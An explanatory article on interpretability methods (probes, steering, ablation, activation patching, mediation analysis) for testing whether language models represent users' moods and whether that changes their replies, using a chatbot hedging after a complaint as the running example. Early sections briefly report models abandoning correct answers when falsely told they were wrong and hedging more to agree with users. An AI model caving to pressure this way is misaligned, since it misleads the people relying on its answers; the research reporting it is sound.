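# Internal representations through which social beliefs may shape what language models write

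## What a social belief inside a language model would be

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of a text from the text before it, and a chatbot is a language model with further training in conversation. People write most text, and they write it for other people, so a model that predicts it well might form internal estimates of what those people believe, want, feel or intend. Such an estimate of another agent's mind is a *social belief*. It can include the agent's attitude to the model itself, for example that a user is hostile, distrusts it or wants reassurance. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what neural networks compute internally, look for these estimates and test whether they change what models write.

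Suppose a chatbot fails to fix a user's spreadsheet formula. The user calls the answer useless, then asks when the Suez Canal opened. The chatbot replies that the canal probably opened in 1869, but that it may be worth checking. Without the complaint, it would have given the same date without hedging.

Real models react to criticism, though unevenly. In *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026), chemistry models were told that their answer was wrong whether or not it was. They abandoned 22–32% of their correct answers and corrected only about 6% of their wrong ones. Rudeness alone has less effect. *Does Tone Change the Answer?* (2025) reports lower accuracy under very rude prompts in 27 of 36 comparisons, mostly by small margins, and no significant effect for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. In *Voice-Native LLMs Hear Frustration but Do Not Listen to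 It* (2026), no model detectably changed the length of its replies or its use of phrases like "sorry" and "I understand" when the user sounded frustrated. So anyone who wants to explain why a particular model hedges has to show first that it does.

### Cue, state, behaviour

If it does, there are two quite different ways it could come about.

The model may have copied a pattern from human writing, where harsh words often come shortly before careful ones. Training could link the two directly. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) found the simplest mechanism for this in tiny one-layer models. They call it a skip-trigram, a pattern of the form "A… BC" in which the model, while processing word B, attends to an earlier word A and raises the probability that C comes next. If A is "useless", B is "canal" and C is "probably", the model produces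 a hedge without representing anything about the user. Larger models can learn far subtler patterns, so this explanation remains possible even where no three-word rule fits.

The model may instead have estimated that the user is annoyed and based its reply on that estimate. This would require fewer links. If twenty kinds of cue (such as an insult, a sarcastic "brilliant", or a third request for the same thing) each affect ten features of a reply, linking every cue directly to every feature takes 200 links, while connecting them through one shared estimate takes 30. The two explanations also lead to different predictions. If the model uses an estimate, a cue that rarely appears near hedging in the training text should still produce hedging, provided it signals annoyance. Changing the estimate inside the model without changing the prompt should also change the reply.

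A claim about social belief is therefore a claim about a chain with three parts. The *social cue* is whatever in the text bears on another agent's mind. The *internal state* is a measurable condition of the network that varies with the cue. The *behaviour* is a measurable property of the output, such as the number of hedges or the choice to refuse. Either link can be missing. A model may register annoyance and do nothing with it, or it may hedge by a route that bypasses the state entirely. (The share of the cue's effect that does pass through the state is called mediation, and measuring it takes formulas and controls of its own.)

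### Other states that could produce the same hedge

An internal state that links a user's complaint to a model's hedging may be about the model's persona rather than about the user. The persona is the character the model plays, including how competent the model takes that character to be. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) compares models whose training gave them a low opinion of their own competence with models whose training gave them a high one. Those with the low opinion answered "I don't know" 7 to 16 percentage points more often, and were 9 to 14 points more likely to stop after being told they were wrong. A complaint could have a similar effect by lowering the model's view of itself. *Gemma Needs Help* (2026) offers some support for this. Google's Gemma expressed growing frustration under repeated negative feedback, but far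 less when the experimenters hid the model's own earlier answers. Much of the reaction therefore seems to depend on the failed answers being visible, and not on the user's displeasure alone.

Hedging may also reflect the model's planned tone rather than a belief about the listener's mood. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) finds that models hedge more when they disagree with a user, wholly or partly, than when they agree. A state that encodes "I am about to contradict someone" would therefore predict hedging quite well, even if it encoded nothing about the listener's mood. The topic can also lead to hedging, because a complaint makes error and dispute part of the subject, and writing on disputed matters is full of hedges whoever is listening.

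Separating these takes an experiment that changes one and holds the others fixed. *Social Priors* (Kumar, Eilender and Anderson, 2026) came close. The researchers trained copies of the open model Qwen3-32B on matched sets of invented articles, reports and forum threads about people using chatbots. The sets shared the same 1,625 scenarios but gave the users different motives, such as helping others or exploiting them. The copies then played a trust game, in which a player holding $10 sends some of it to a partner, the sum triples, and the partner may return a share. When the partner had an exploitative record, the copy trained on the exploitation documents sent 8 cents on average to a person, but $7.19 when a random device with the same record decided the return. General stinginess or pessimism would not explain this difference.

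Kumar and colleagues also tested the rival explanations directly. Holding the model near its usual assistant persona barely changed the sums, and moderate pushes along negative-emotion directions changed them by at most 13 cents. Copies trained on stories of misfortune that was nobody's fault described users as manipulative in 4% of cases, compared with 36% for the exploitation copy. These results are good evidence that a model's view of other people can vary separately from its persona and from emotional tone. They are weaker evidence about the canal question, because here training gave the model a standing expectation, whereas there the model has to infer the user's annoyance on the spot. The exploitation copy's persona also drifted furthest from the original, so a model's persona and its view of other people can change together even where one does not explain the other.

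### Inside a transformer

Looking for such a state requires knowing where a model could store it. Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts the text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each into a vector, which is a list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of *layers*. In each layer, attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a feed-forward network processes each token's vector separately. The final vector at the last token determines the probabilities for the next token, so anything in the conversation that affects the next word must do so through that vector.

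Layers do not replace the vector they receive. They add to it. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, write the step from layer $l$ to the next as

$$x^{l+1} = x^{l} + \text{attention}(x^{l}) + \text{feed-forward}(x^{l} + \text{attention}(x^{l})).$$

Elhage and colleagues named this running sum the *residual stream*. Every layer reads from it and writes to it, and what one layer writes stays there unless a later layer removes it. The numbers a model computes while it processes text, including those in the stream, are called *activations*.

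Real residual streams have hundreds to tens of thousands of numbers per token, but three are enough to show the methods. Suppose the stream at the end of the user's message begins at (1, 0, 2). In the run with the complaint, an attention head picks up information from the word "useless" and adds (2, 2, 0), which gives (3, 2, 2). In the run without the complaint, the same head adds (0, −1, 0), which gives (1, −1, 2).

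A researcher now collects activations from many conversations. They average (4, 3, 2) when the user is annoyed and (1, −1, 2) when the user is contented. The difference is (3, 4, 0), which becomes (0.6, 0.8, 0) when scaled to length one. This vector gives a *direction*, a line in the space of activations along which annoyance appears to vary. A *probe* is a simple classifier that predicts a property from the activations. Here it multiplies each activation by the matching entry of the direction and adds the results. The annoyed average scores 4.8 and the contented average −0.2, so a sensible cut-off is the midpoint, 2.3. The complaint run scores 3 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.8 = 3.4, which is above the cut-off, so the probe labels the user annoyed.

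So far this is only reading. Three further methods change the vector and let the model carry on writing:

| What the researcher does to the complaint run | Vector | Probe score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (3, 2, 2) | 3.4 |
| *Steering*: add −5 times the direction | (0, −2, 2) | −1.6 |
| *Ablation*: remove the part along the direction | (0.96, −0.72, 2) | 0 |
| *Activation patching*: copy in the vector from the run without the complaint | (1, −1, 2) | −0.2 |

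If the hedge disappears under these changes, the state contributed to it. But each method can mislead. Ablation sets the position on this line to zero, which is close to the average for contented users, so the result is closer to a model that represents its user as happy than to one with no representation of the user. Patching transfers everything in the vector, including information unrelated to annoyance. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) cites a warning from the interpretability researchers Heimersheim and Nanda that patching shows a causal contribution in one particular setup, not the model's whole algorithm.

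Steering a model's view of one attribute of the user can also change its answers about other attributes. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (Holmov, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses essentially the steering method in the table, which adds a multiple of the difference between two class averages, $h' = h + \alpha(\mu_{\text{target}} - \mu_{\text{source}})$, but it computes the averages in a compressed vector of 128 numbers and maps the result back into the model. Steering Llama-3.1-8B towards a new view of one attribute flipped its answers about that attribute 78% of the time and its answers about other attributes 37% of the time.

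A direction also may not line up with any single neuron. According to Zhang and colleagues, networks represent more concepts than they have neurons by storing them along nearly perpendicular directions. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that tries to separate these concepts. It rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few active components, called *learned features*, from a very long list. For the complaint run, it might return 3.4 units of a feature that is active when a speaker is annoyed and 2 units of one that is active for questions about dates. This method is useful because researchers don't have to decide beforehand to look for annoyance, though they still have to inspect the feature afterwards to work out what it represents.

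It may seem odd that methods this simple find anything. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, give a reason why simple probes are the right ones. Every component that reads the residual stream begins by multiplying it by a fixed table of numbers, which is the same kind of operation as a linear probe. Whatever such a probe recovers is therefore within reach of the next component's first step. (Within reach is all it shows. The next component may ignore it.)

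### Why human text could teach a model to estimate minds

Language models are trained on text, without direct access to what its writers believed, wanted or felt. In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) argues that inferring these hidden causes would help a model predict the rest of a text, because people's beliefs and desires give rise to intentions, which in turn shape what they write. Andreas claims that models sometimes infer partial representations of the beliefs, desires and intentions of the agents who produced a text or are mentioned in it, and that these representations then drive what the models write.

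A toy experiment shows how this can happen. Andreas imagined an encyclopedia written by three types of author: one believes one set of propositions, another believes a different set, and the third believes both, including the contradictions. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 ten-sentence articles without author labels. By the fifth token, a linear probe could identify the author's type from the network's activations with 98% accuracy. When Andreas set the network's starting state to the average for the first type, 89% of its output consisted of propositions that type believes. Other researchers had earlier found something similar in a network they trained on 82 million Amazon reviews. One neuron predicted whether a review was favourable with 92% accuracy, and fixing its value high or low controlled the sentiment of the reviews the network wrote.

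Both of these concern the writer's own mind, but predicting dialogue also involves the listener's. In a novel or a forum thread, what a speaker says next depends on what the speaker thinks the other person feels. People apologise to someone they think is hurt, and explain again to someone they think is lost. A model can therefore predict an apology better if it estimates how hurt the listener seems to the speaker. Later training adds to this pressure, because developers reward chatbots for replies that people rate highly, and guessing what someone wants makes it easier to please them. This doesn't show that any given model makes such estimates, only that training favours them and could teach a model to make them.

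A social belief may belong to a character the model is writing rather than to the network as a whole. In Andreas's view, a network trained on text by millions of authors who disagree has no single set of beliefs, because the beliefs belong to the agents it models in a given context. The estimate that a user is annoyed may then be something the network assigns to the assistant character whose lines it is writing. Whether the belief belongs to the network or the character makes little difference for predicting the reply.

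### When a state counts as a belief

In this literature, "belief" means a measurable state that carries information and affects behaviour, and it implies nothing about consciousness. Philosophers have tried to specify what a state must do to count as a belief even in this limited sense.

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, cuts a model in two at some activation. The upstream part turns the input into the activation, and the downstream part turns the activation into the output. The activations represent a property of the input if they meet three criteria:

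- *Information*: the activations bear information about the property.
- *Use*: the system uses that information to perform its task.
- *Misrepresentation*: the activations could, at least in principle, get the property wrong.

In the canal case, a probe would test whether the internal state carries the information, and ablation would test whether the model uses it. Misrepresentation would occur if a regular user wrote "useless as ever" as a joke and the model represented the remark as hostile and hedged its reply. If a researcher corrects that state and the hedging stops, the mistaken state explains the hedging.

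The last criterion, that a representation can be wrong, has been contentious. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) points out that on one classic definition, a state carries the information that something is so only if it is so. An activation could then never carry the information that the joker is hostile when the joker isn't, so a looser notion of information is needed. *Representation in large language models* (2025) would drop the criterion, arguing that representation and misrepresentation do not explain anything by themselves. Harding ties representation to a task, which the paper also resists in any general theory. That tie does little harm in experiments on social beliefs, since each experiment has a task anyway. The possibility of error seems worth keeping, because people worry about models that misread their users.

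Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, set further requirements for a state to count as a belief that a sentence is true. They give four criteria, each of which a state can meet to a greater or lesser degree. *Accuracy* means that what a probe decodes is right on questions the model ought to get right. *Coherence* means that the decoded belief is logically consistent and stays the same when the sentence is rephrased. *Uniformity* means that one way of decoding works across subjects, so that a probe for annoyance in coding sessions also works in conversations about recipes. *Use* is close to Harding's use criterion. Accuracy alone can mislead. Herrmann and Levinstein had earlier retested probes that seemed to detect whether a model believed a sentence, and when they added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on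 common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. A probe for hostility that had only learned to detect swear words would fail in the same way.

*Functional Emotion Without Character* (Zare, 2026) applies these four standards to representations of emotion in language models. Use has the best support there, coherence has some, and uniformity is not yet established. Zare argues that accuracy has no direct counterpart, because emotions are fitting or unfitting rather than true or false. This objection is fair if the emotion is supposed to be the model's own, but it is much weaker against a social belief such as "the user is annoyed", which is either true or false.

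Holmov and colleagues stress that what matters is who the model believes the user to be, which may differ from who the user is. A probe can therefore measure the model's belief accurately even when that belief is false. We need to know the belief to explain the hedge, whereas we need to know whether it is true to assess how well the model judges people.

Game theory defines a belief more narrowly, as a probability distribution over hidden variables. In the canal case, the hidden variable is the user's mood. Suppose the model starts with a 20% chance that the user is annoyed, or odds of 1 to 4, and that annoyed users are eight times as likely as others to call an answer useless. If the user calls the answer useless, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by eight, to 2 to 1, which is a probability of two thirds. A model whose internal estimate rose only to 30% would have underreacted, and a researcher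 could calculate by how much. Sobotka and colleagues use this definition for games, where the rules fix the hidden variables and the right answer is known. They mainly test whether the belief is accurate, and they deliberately don't require the model to use it, so a model can hold an accurate belief about its opponent that has no effect on how it plays.

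## How to test whether a represented belief shapes the output

A model can represent a belief without using it, so finding the representation is only weak evidence that it shapes the output. To show that the chatbot hedges about the Suez Canal because it represents the user as annoyed or distrustful, a researcher has to rule out other explanations. The following six tests do this, ordered from weakest to strongest.

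| Test | What the researcher has to show | What this rules out |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Decoding | A probe reads the belief from the activations better than it reads arbitrary labels, and better than a classifier reads it from the raw text | The probe has only learned the cue words |
| 2. Prediction | In untouched runs with the same cue, the decoded value predicts the behaviour | The state has nothing to do with the behaviour |
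| 3. Steering | Moving the state moves the behaviour in proportion, and equally large pushes in other directions do not | The state and the behaviour merely share a cause |
| 4. Removal | Patching or ablating the state takes away the cue's effect | The state can change the behaviour, but the cue works by another route |
| 5. Match | Steered output resembles what the model writes when the cue is really there | The push works in a way that never occurs in normal use |
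| 6. Ownership | The state follows the other agent's mind | The state is about the model's persona, its planned reply or the topic |

A state can pass a later test and still fail an earlier one, and each test has its own ways of going wrong.

### Decoding

Because a probe is trained, it may succeed by learning the task itself instead of reading off something the model has computed. A *control task* checks for this. Researchers randomly assign each insult to one of two groups, so that conversations containing "useless" might go into group A and those containing "hopeless" into group B, and train the same kind of probe to tell the groups apart. If it does as well on these arbitrary groups as on annoyance, then the activations encode the words and the probe has learned which words go with which label.

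The other comparison is with a classifier that sees only the text. Everything the activations contain about this particular user came from the conversation, so a probe can't know more than a perfect reader would. What it can show is that the model has already done some of the reading. Suppose that counting words identifies annoyed users 88% of the time and the probe manages 89%. There is then little reason to think the model represents anything beyond the words. The informative conversations are those where the words mislead, such as "useless as ever" between friends, or icy politeness. (Probes trained on explicit insults can fail on exactly these, and in games the record of past moves takes the place of the raw text.)

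A probe that beats both comparisons may still be reading information the model never uses. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, cite a case from Konrad and colleagues in which a linear probe could read moral framing from a pretrained model's activations, yet the framing had no measurable effect on the model's verdicts. The direction that encoded the framing was nearly perpendicular to the direction that determines the verdict.

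### Prediction

The easiest way to gather evidence that a model uses a represented belief requires no intervention. A researcher can collect several hundred conversations that end with the same complaint but differ in what came before, then check whether the model hedges more when the probe decodes more annoyance. The complaint has to stay the same because differences in it could raise both the probe score and the hedging, making the two correlate even if neither affected the other.

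Holding the complaint fixed does not remove every shared cause of the decoded value and the output. A difficult subject may lead to more failed answers, which could make the user seem more annoyed and also give the model good reason to hedge. A null result is also ambiguous, because the decoded value may vary too little among these conversations to predict anything.

### Steering and its controls

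Steering avoids the problem of shared causes because the researcher changes the model's internal state without changing the input text. If the model hedges because it takes the user to be distrustful, it should hedge more as the researcher adds more of the distrust direction, and subtracting the direction should remove the hedges.

Any large enough change to a model's activations disturbs the model and may well make it hedge, so the usual control is to add a random vector of the same length. This control is weak because a random vector mostly misses the directions that later layers use. The residual stream of Llama 2-7B-Chat has 4,096 numbers per token, and in a space that size a random direction is almost perpendicular to any given one (the cosine is typically about 1/64). A stricter control uses directions that represent something else. If making the user seem older produces as many hedges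 as making the user seem distrustful, the hedging isn't about distrust. The steering by Holmov and colleagues showed that this kind of spillover is a real worry.

The size of the push also matters. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) studied four chat models judging whether statements were true. They scaled each component that carries the verdict so that +1 was its value on the current statement and −1 was its value on a matching statement with the opposite answer, then set it to values within and beyond that range. Between −1 and +1, most of the later components they tracked responded linearly. Lines fitted at three values predicted the responses at two others with a median error of 9% of each component's range. Beyond −1, the responses levelled off. It is therefore reasonable to expect the effect to be proportional to the push within the range that ordinary text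 produces, but not far outside it. In the earlier toy example, the annoyed and contented averages were 5 apart, so the push of −5 corresponds to moving from +1 to −1 on this scale.

Steering can also produce hedges without touching a belief. A model scores each possible next word by comparing its final vector with that word's output vector, and the score is called a *logit*. By the formula Ahmad and colleagues use, writing an amount $a$ along a direction $\omega$ moves the logit of word $t$ directly by

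$$a \, \langle W_t, \omega \rangle,$$

where $W_t$ is the word's output vector and the brackets mean multiplying entry by entry and adding up. (This is before a final rescaling.) Suppose the distrust direction is (0.6, 0.8, 0) and the output vector of "probably" is (0.5, 0.25, 0). The product is 0.5, so adding 5 units raises the logit by 2.5 and multiplies the odds of "probably", against a word the push leaves alone, by about 12. The hedge appears whether or not any later layer treats the user as distrustful. An early push can do this as well as a late one, because the residual stream carries it forward.

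One remedy is to subtract from the steering direction its overlap with the output vectors of common hedging words. Another is to steer only at the tokens of the user's message. The residual stream at those positions doesn't directly determine the words of the reply, so steering there can affect the reply only through attention heads, though a head could still copy the steering direction to later positions. It also helps to measure a behaviour that doesn't depend on a short list of words, such as whether the model offers a source.

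### Steering that reverses

An intervention can shift a model's outputs in the intended direction on average while shifting many individual outputs the opposite way. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested a standard method on Llama 2-7B-Chat. The method pairs each of 250 questions with one answer that shows a trait and one that doesn't, then averages the differences between the two sets of activations. Adding this average to the residual stream at layer 13 is supposed to strengthen the trait. Braun tried it on 36 sets of multiple-choice questions, each covering a different trait, such as preferring 10 dollars now to 100 dollars in a week.

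On average across all the sets, steering made the intended answer more likely, but it made that answer less likely on about a third of the individual questions. That share ranged from 3% in some sets to 50% in others, where steering was as likely to have the wrong effect as the right one. In the canal case, a 15-point rise in hedging could therefore mean that every conversation became a little more hedged, or that many became much more hedged while a large minority became less so. The second pattern fits badly with a model whose output depends on a single estimate of distrust.

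Braun found two properties that predict where steering will be reliable. The first is whether the individual differences agree in direction. In the most steerable sets a typical difference was about twice as long as the average of them all. In the least steerable it was more than four times as long, because the differences pointed in different ways and cancelled. The second is how far apart the two kinds of answer lie along the steering line, relative to their spread:

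$$d' = \frac{|\mu_+ - \mu_-|}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}(\sigma_+^2 + \sigma_-^2)}}.$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the mean and variance of the activations' positions on the line, for answers with (+) and without (−) the trait. A researcher can compute both before steering the model.

Braun also built steering vectors for the same traits from seven kinds of prompt. Some of these vectors were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of only 0.07, yet the seven kinds performed about equally well overall. This makes it hard to call a successful steering vector the model's single representation of anything, because two nearly perpendicular directions can't both be the one line along which the model stores a trait.

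*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025), the workshop version of this work, cautions that the results come from one model and from multiple-choice questions. The model dates from 2023, and the rates of reversal may well differ in current models. Some of the reversals may also come from models' bias towards particular answer tokens, such as "A" over "B", to which Tan and colleagues had earlier traced part of the unreliability. Whatever the rates are, a steering study that reports only a mean leaves out how often the effect reversed.

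### Total and indirect effects

Steering shows that a state can change the behaviour, but not that the cue works through that state. Statisticians study that question with mediation analysis. *Do Factual Recall Mechanisms Carry over from Text to Speech* (2026) credits Vig and colleagues (2020) with making it a standard tool for language models, where it is also called activation patching.

Write $c$ for the conversation so far, with 0 for a friendly history and 1 for a distrustful one. Let $M(c)$ be the internal state the model computes after that history, and let $Y(c, m)$ be the share of hedged answers when the history is $c$ and the researcher sets the state to $m$. The *total effect* of the cue is

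$$TE = Y(1, M(1)) - Y(0, M(0)).$$

The *indirect effect* is the part that passes through the state. One way to measure it is to keep the friendly history and insert the distrustful state:

$$IE_{\text{insert}} = Y(0, M(1)) - Y(0, M(0)).$$

Another is to keep the distrustful history and remove its state, by patching in the friendly one:

$$IE_{\text{remove}} = Y(1, M(1)) - Y(1, M(0)).$$

The effect that remains after the removal is the *direct effect*, $Y(1, M(0)) - Y(0, M(0))$, which reaches the answer by all other routes. The direct effect and $IE_{\text{remove}}$ always add up to the total effect.

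Here is an invented example. A chatbot answers factual questions after one of the two histories, and the four combinations give these shares of hedged answers:

| | State from the friendly run | State from the distrustful run |
|---|---|---|
| Friendly history | 20% | 35% |
| Distrustful history | 40% | 50% |

Hedging is 20% in the friendly run and 50% in the distrustful run, so the total effect is 30 points. Inserting the distrustful state into the friendly run raises hedging to 35%, so the indirect effect is 15 points. A random patch of the same size raises it to 21%, so about 1 of those 15 points comes from disturbing the model at all. The reverse patch, which inserts the friendly state into the distrustful run, lowers hedging by only 10 points, to 40%.

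The same state therefore accounts for half of the effect by one measure and a third by the other. If the state and the other routes simply added up, the two figures would be equal. *Cumulative Natural Direct and Indirect Effects for Causal Mediation Analysis* (2026) sets out both the simple linear model, in which they do add up, and a version with an interaction term. With $c$ and $m$ each 0 or 1, the numbers here fit

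$$Y = 20 + 20c + 15m - 5cm.$$

The −5 means that the state and the other routes overlap. Inserting the state adds 15 points of hedging, but removing it from a distrustful conversation takes away only 10, because something else makes up the other 5. The model might keep a second copy of the belief elsewhere, or later layers might read the hostile words again. The gap is wider on the log-odds scale, where insertion produces 0.77 of a total 1.39 and removal takes away 0.41, so it is not caused by a ceiling on percentages, which that scale removes. A small effect of insertion and a large effect of removal would have suggested that the state is necessary but works only together with something else in the conversation.

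Either way, 20 of the 30 points remain when the state stays at its friendly value. A fair summary of this experiment would be that the model's belief that the user distrusts it is one of at least two routes to the hedging, rather than the only one.

The example has no random patch in the distrustful run, so some of the 10 points might come from damage caused by the patching itself. A 5-point asymmetry also takes many answers to establish. With 200 independent answers in each of the four cells, its standard error is 6.6 points, and a 95% interval would exclude zero only with roughly 1,400 answers per cell.

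Published papers call both measures "the indirect effect". *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* (2026) defines it with the cue present, which gives 10 here. *Do Factual Recall Mechanisms Carry over from Text to Speech* starts from a corrupted prompt and restores a state from the original, which corresponds to 15. Readers can tell which measure a paper uses by checking which run received the patch.

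The result also depends on how many positions are patched. Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that, for two prompts of equal length, copying every position of a layer reproduces the other run exactly. The indirect effect then equals the total effect whatever the layer represents, so such a patch provides no evidence about beliefs. A narrower patch can have more than the total effect. In the small model Pythia-410m, copying the states at two words of a movie review had about 120% of the effect of changing the review itself, so the ratio of indirect to total effect can't be read as the share that a state mediates.

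### Patches that create the effect they measure

Researchers often want to patch a single direction, because a whole vector contains much besides the belief. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) uses a network with three hidden units to show how this can go wrong. The network takes a number $x$, computes the hidden vector $(x, 0, x)$, and outputs 0 times the first unit plus 2 times the second plus 1 times the third, which is just $x$. The first unit carries the input but doesn't affect the output, because its output weight is 0. The second would affect the output, but it is always 0, so the output comes entirely from the third.

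Suppose we patch along the direction halfway between the first two units, $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1. The runs differ by 4 on the first unit, and the patch splits this difference between the two units, adding (2, 2, 0). The hidden vector goes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. By the usual standard the direction carries the input, since the patched network behaves exactly as if the input had been 5. But the patch doesn't change the third unit, which normally carries the signal. It uses information in the first unit, which normally has no effect on the output, to activate the second, which is normally inactive. In a chatbot, the first unit might correspond to an unused record of the user's distrust, and the second to some way of producing hedges. Patching along their sum would make it look as though the record of distrust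 normally causes the hedging.

Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small. They gave the model unfinished sentences in which Mary and John go shopping and John then hands something to someone. The model should continue with "Mary", and it relies partly on which name came first. The researchers used *distributed alignment search*, which trains a direction so that patching along it has the desired effect. In one feed-forward layer, patching along the learned direction removed 46.7% of the model's preference for the right name. Patching the whole layer, which contains that direction, increased the preference by 8%. When they deleted the part of the direction that the layer's output weights map to zero, the reduction from patching along it fell to 13.5%.

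Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), some of whom had developed distributed alignment search, raised several objections in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They first applied the deletion check to the toy network's third unit, the one that actually determines the output. Part of that unit's direction also lies among the directions the output ignores. With that part deleted, the patch moves the output from 1 to only 1.8, so the check wrongly rejects the correct unit.

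This arithmetic depends on leaving the trimmed direction at its reduced length. The patching formula of Makelov and colleagues requires a direction of length one, and the trimmed direction, rescaled to that length, moves the output all the way to 5. The illusory direction becomes the same line when trimmed and rescaled, and also gives 5. The check gives the same result for both directions in this network, so Wu and colleagues are right that the toy example doesn't validate the check. Makelov and colleagues concede that the labels in the toy example are artificial, since rotating the hidden units swaps the faithful and illusory directions.

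The dispute over GPT-2 is more substantial. Wu and colleagues pointed out that the direction that shifted 46.7% of the preference between names changed the predicted name in only 4.2% of cases, compared with around 85% in their own work on another model. They interpreted this as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components usually contribute to the same task, so one that shifts half of the preference is important even if it rarely changes the answer by itself. Wu and colleagues also reject the word "illusion", and would take well-supported cases as evidence of hidden causal structure.

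Tanyel and Ayvaz compared the effect of a learned direction with the effect of copying the whole state at the same site. Copying the whole state involves no training, so its effect is what the network itself passes through that site. In six small models, the learned direction had a significantly larger effect at 16,489 of 18,221 combinations of sentence region and layer. In one movie review, copying the whole state at the verb "cherished" at layer 10 produced 0.09 of the total effect, whereas the learned direction produced 0.86. Most of this excess disappeared when they froze the model's attention patterns.

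Their explanation is geometric. To a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts of a state add up to the effect of the whole. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the remainder shifts the output in the opposite direction, and training that rewards a larger effect will favor such parts. When they instead trained the direction to match the whole-state effect, its effect was close to that of the whole state. The difference between class averages also came close, with 0.88 of the whole-state effect over the sites they compared. This is reassuring for research on social beliefs that uses such differences, but it applies only to patching, because they did not test steering or ablation.

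They recommend reporting the whole-state effect beside any learned one, and not treating a site as used if the whole state has no effect there. This comparison does not settle how to interpret a learned effect that exceeds the whole-state effect, since a direction in GPT-2's residual stream that Makelov and colleagues validated with several further experiments also exceeded it (140.7% against 123.6%). But it does help distinguish what someone could make the model do at a given site from what the model does there unaided.

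### Ablation and compensation

Ablation can also make a state look less important than it is. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, disabled an attention layer in a 7-billion-parameter model that was recalling facts. In their examples, a later attention layer contributed more than before and partly made up for the loss. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found similar compensation across models, though it was imperfect and noisy. The compensation can still be large. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) measured 0.97 logits of repair in GPT-2 XL with ten attention heads disabled, including 0.51 from components outside the groups already known to be involved.

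Backup components are hard to spot while the main components work. GPT-2 Small has eight known backup heads for the Mary-and-John task. In *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026), disabling heads one at a time ranks a random backup head above a random other head only 60% of the time, where chance is 50%. Disabling the main heads first raises the figure to 94%.

Ahmad and colleagues argue that much of this apparent repair is existing opposition getting weaker. In their true-or-false task, one or two neurons contributed more than half of each model's verdict, while other components steadily pushed against them. When the researchers weakened the main neurons, the opposition shrank too, which looks like compensation although nothing new became active. Of 81 downstream directions, 68 changed linearly as the main neurons were weakened, and 52 of those 68 opposed them.

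A counterweight that responds linearly would dampen insertion and removal equally, so it cannot explain why inserting the state in the invented hedging experiment had a 15-point effect and removing it only a 10-point effect. A backup that takes over only when the main state is missing could explain the difference, because it would dampen only removal. A researcher could test this by removing the state and the suspected backup together and checking whether the effect exceeds 10 points.

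Ahmad and colleagues also point out that ablation shifts the state by an unknown amount. Setting a component to zero or to its average leaves the state at a different point on the scale for each prompt. In the earlier toy example, where the annoyed average is +1 and the contented average is −1, ablation leaves the state at −0.92, which is nearly a full reversal.

### Comparing steered output with the real thing

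Steering may make a model hedge as often as it would with a distrustful user without reproducing the other effects of that distrust. After a real conversation with a distrustful user, a chatbot might also cite more sources, make fewer jokes and ask whether the user wants to check the answer. If steering adds hedges but changes none of these, it has probably acted on a representation that controls hedging, not on the belief that the user is distrustful. The changes need not be as large as those after the real conversation, but they should be in the same proportions, so a state that carries half of the conversation's effect should reproduce about half of each change.

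The effect of changing the real cue also helps show whether an intervention is too strong. Tanyel and Ayvaz found that a learned direction in the movie-review task, patched just before the output, moved the answer three times as far as changing the review did, which is more than anything in the review itself could have done. Braun, reviewing earlier work, notes that strong steering also degrades the text. A drop in fluency at the steering strength that produces the hedges suggests that the model has left its normal range.

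Bao and colleagues train a direction to reproduce the probabilities of all next words in the real run, not just to raise the probability of one answer. But Tanyel and Ayvaz found that this objective produced effects at 3,720 of the 4,630 sites where copying the whole state had no significant positive effect. A direction can produce the right output through a mechanism the model doesn't normally use, so a good match doesn't replace the removal test.

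### Whose mind the state is about

A state could pass all of these tests without being about the user. It might instead track hostile language in general, the model's low opinion of its own persona, or a plan to disagree. Researchers can test for the first possibility by changing the speaker. "This is useless" could be the user's comment on the chatbot's answer, the user's quotation of a manager, or a line from one character to another in a story the user has pasted in. Only the first is much evidence of the user's attitude to the chatbot. If a state responds equally to all three, it represents hostile language.

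A researcher can separate a model's belief about the user from its planned tone by varying the user's trust and the correct answer independently. Half of the users are trusting and half distrustful, and within each half the correct answer sometimes confirms what the user said and sometimes contradicts it. A representation of the user's trust should differ between trusting and distrustful users but not between confirming and contradicting answers. A representation of planned tone should show the opposite pattern. If a direction varies with both factors, it mixes the two, and steering along it can't show whether the belief or the planned tone produces the hedges.

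Reading the model's state early also helps. In a standard language model, as McGrath and colleagues note, activations at one token can't depend on later tokens. The state at the end of the complaint, before the user asks about the canal, therefore can't contain a plan for answering that question. It could still contain a general readiness to be careful, so the crossed design remains necessary.

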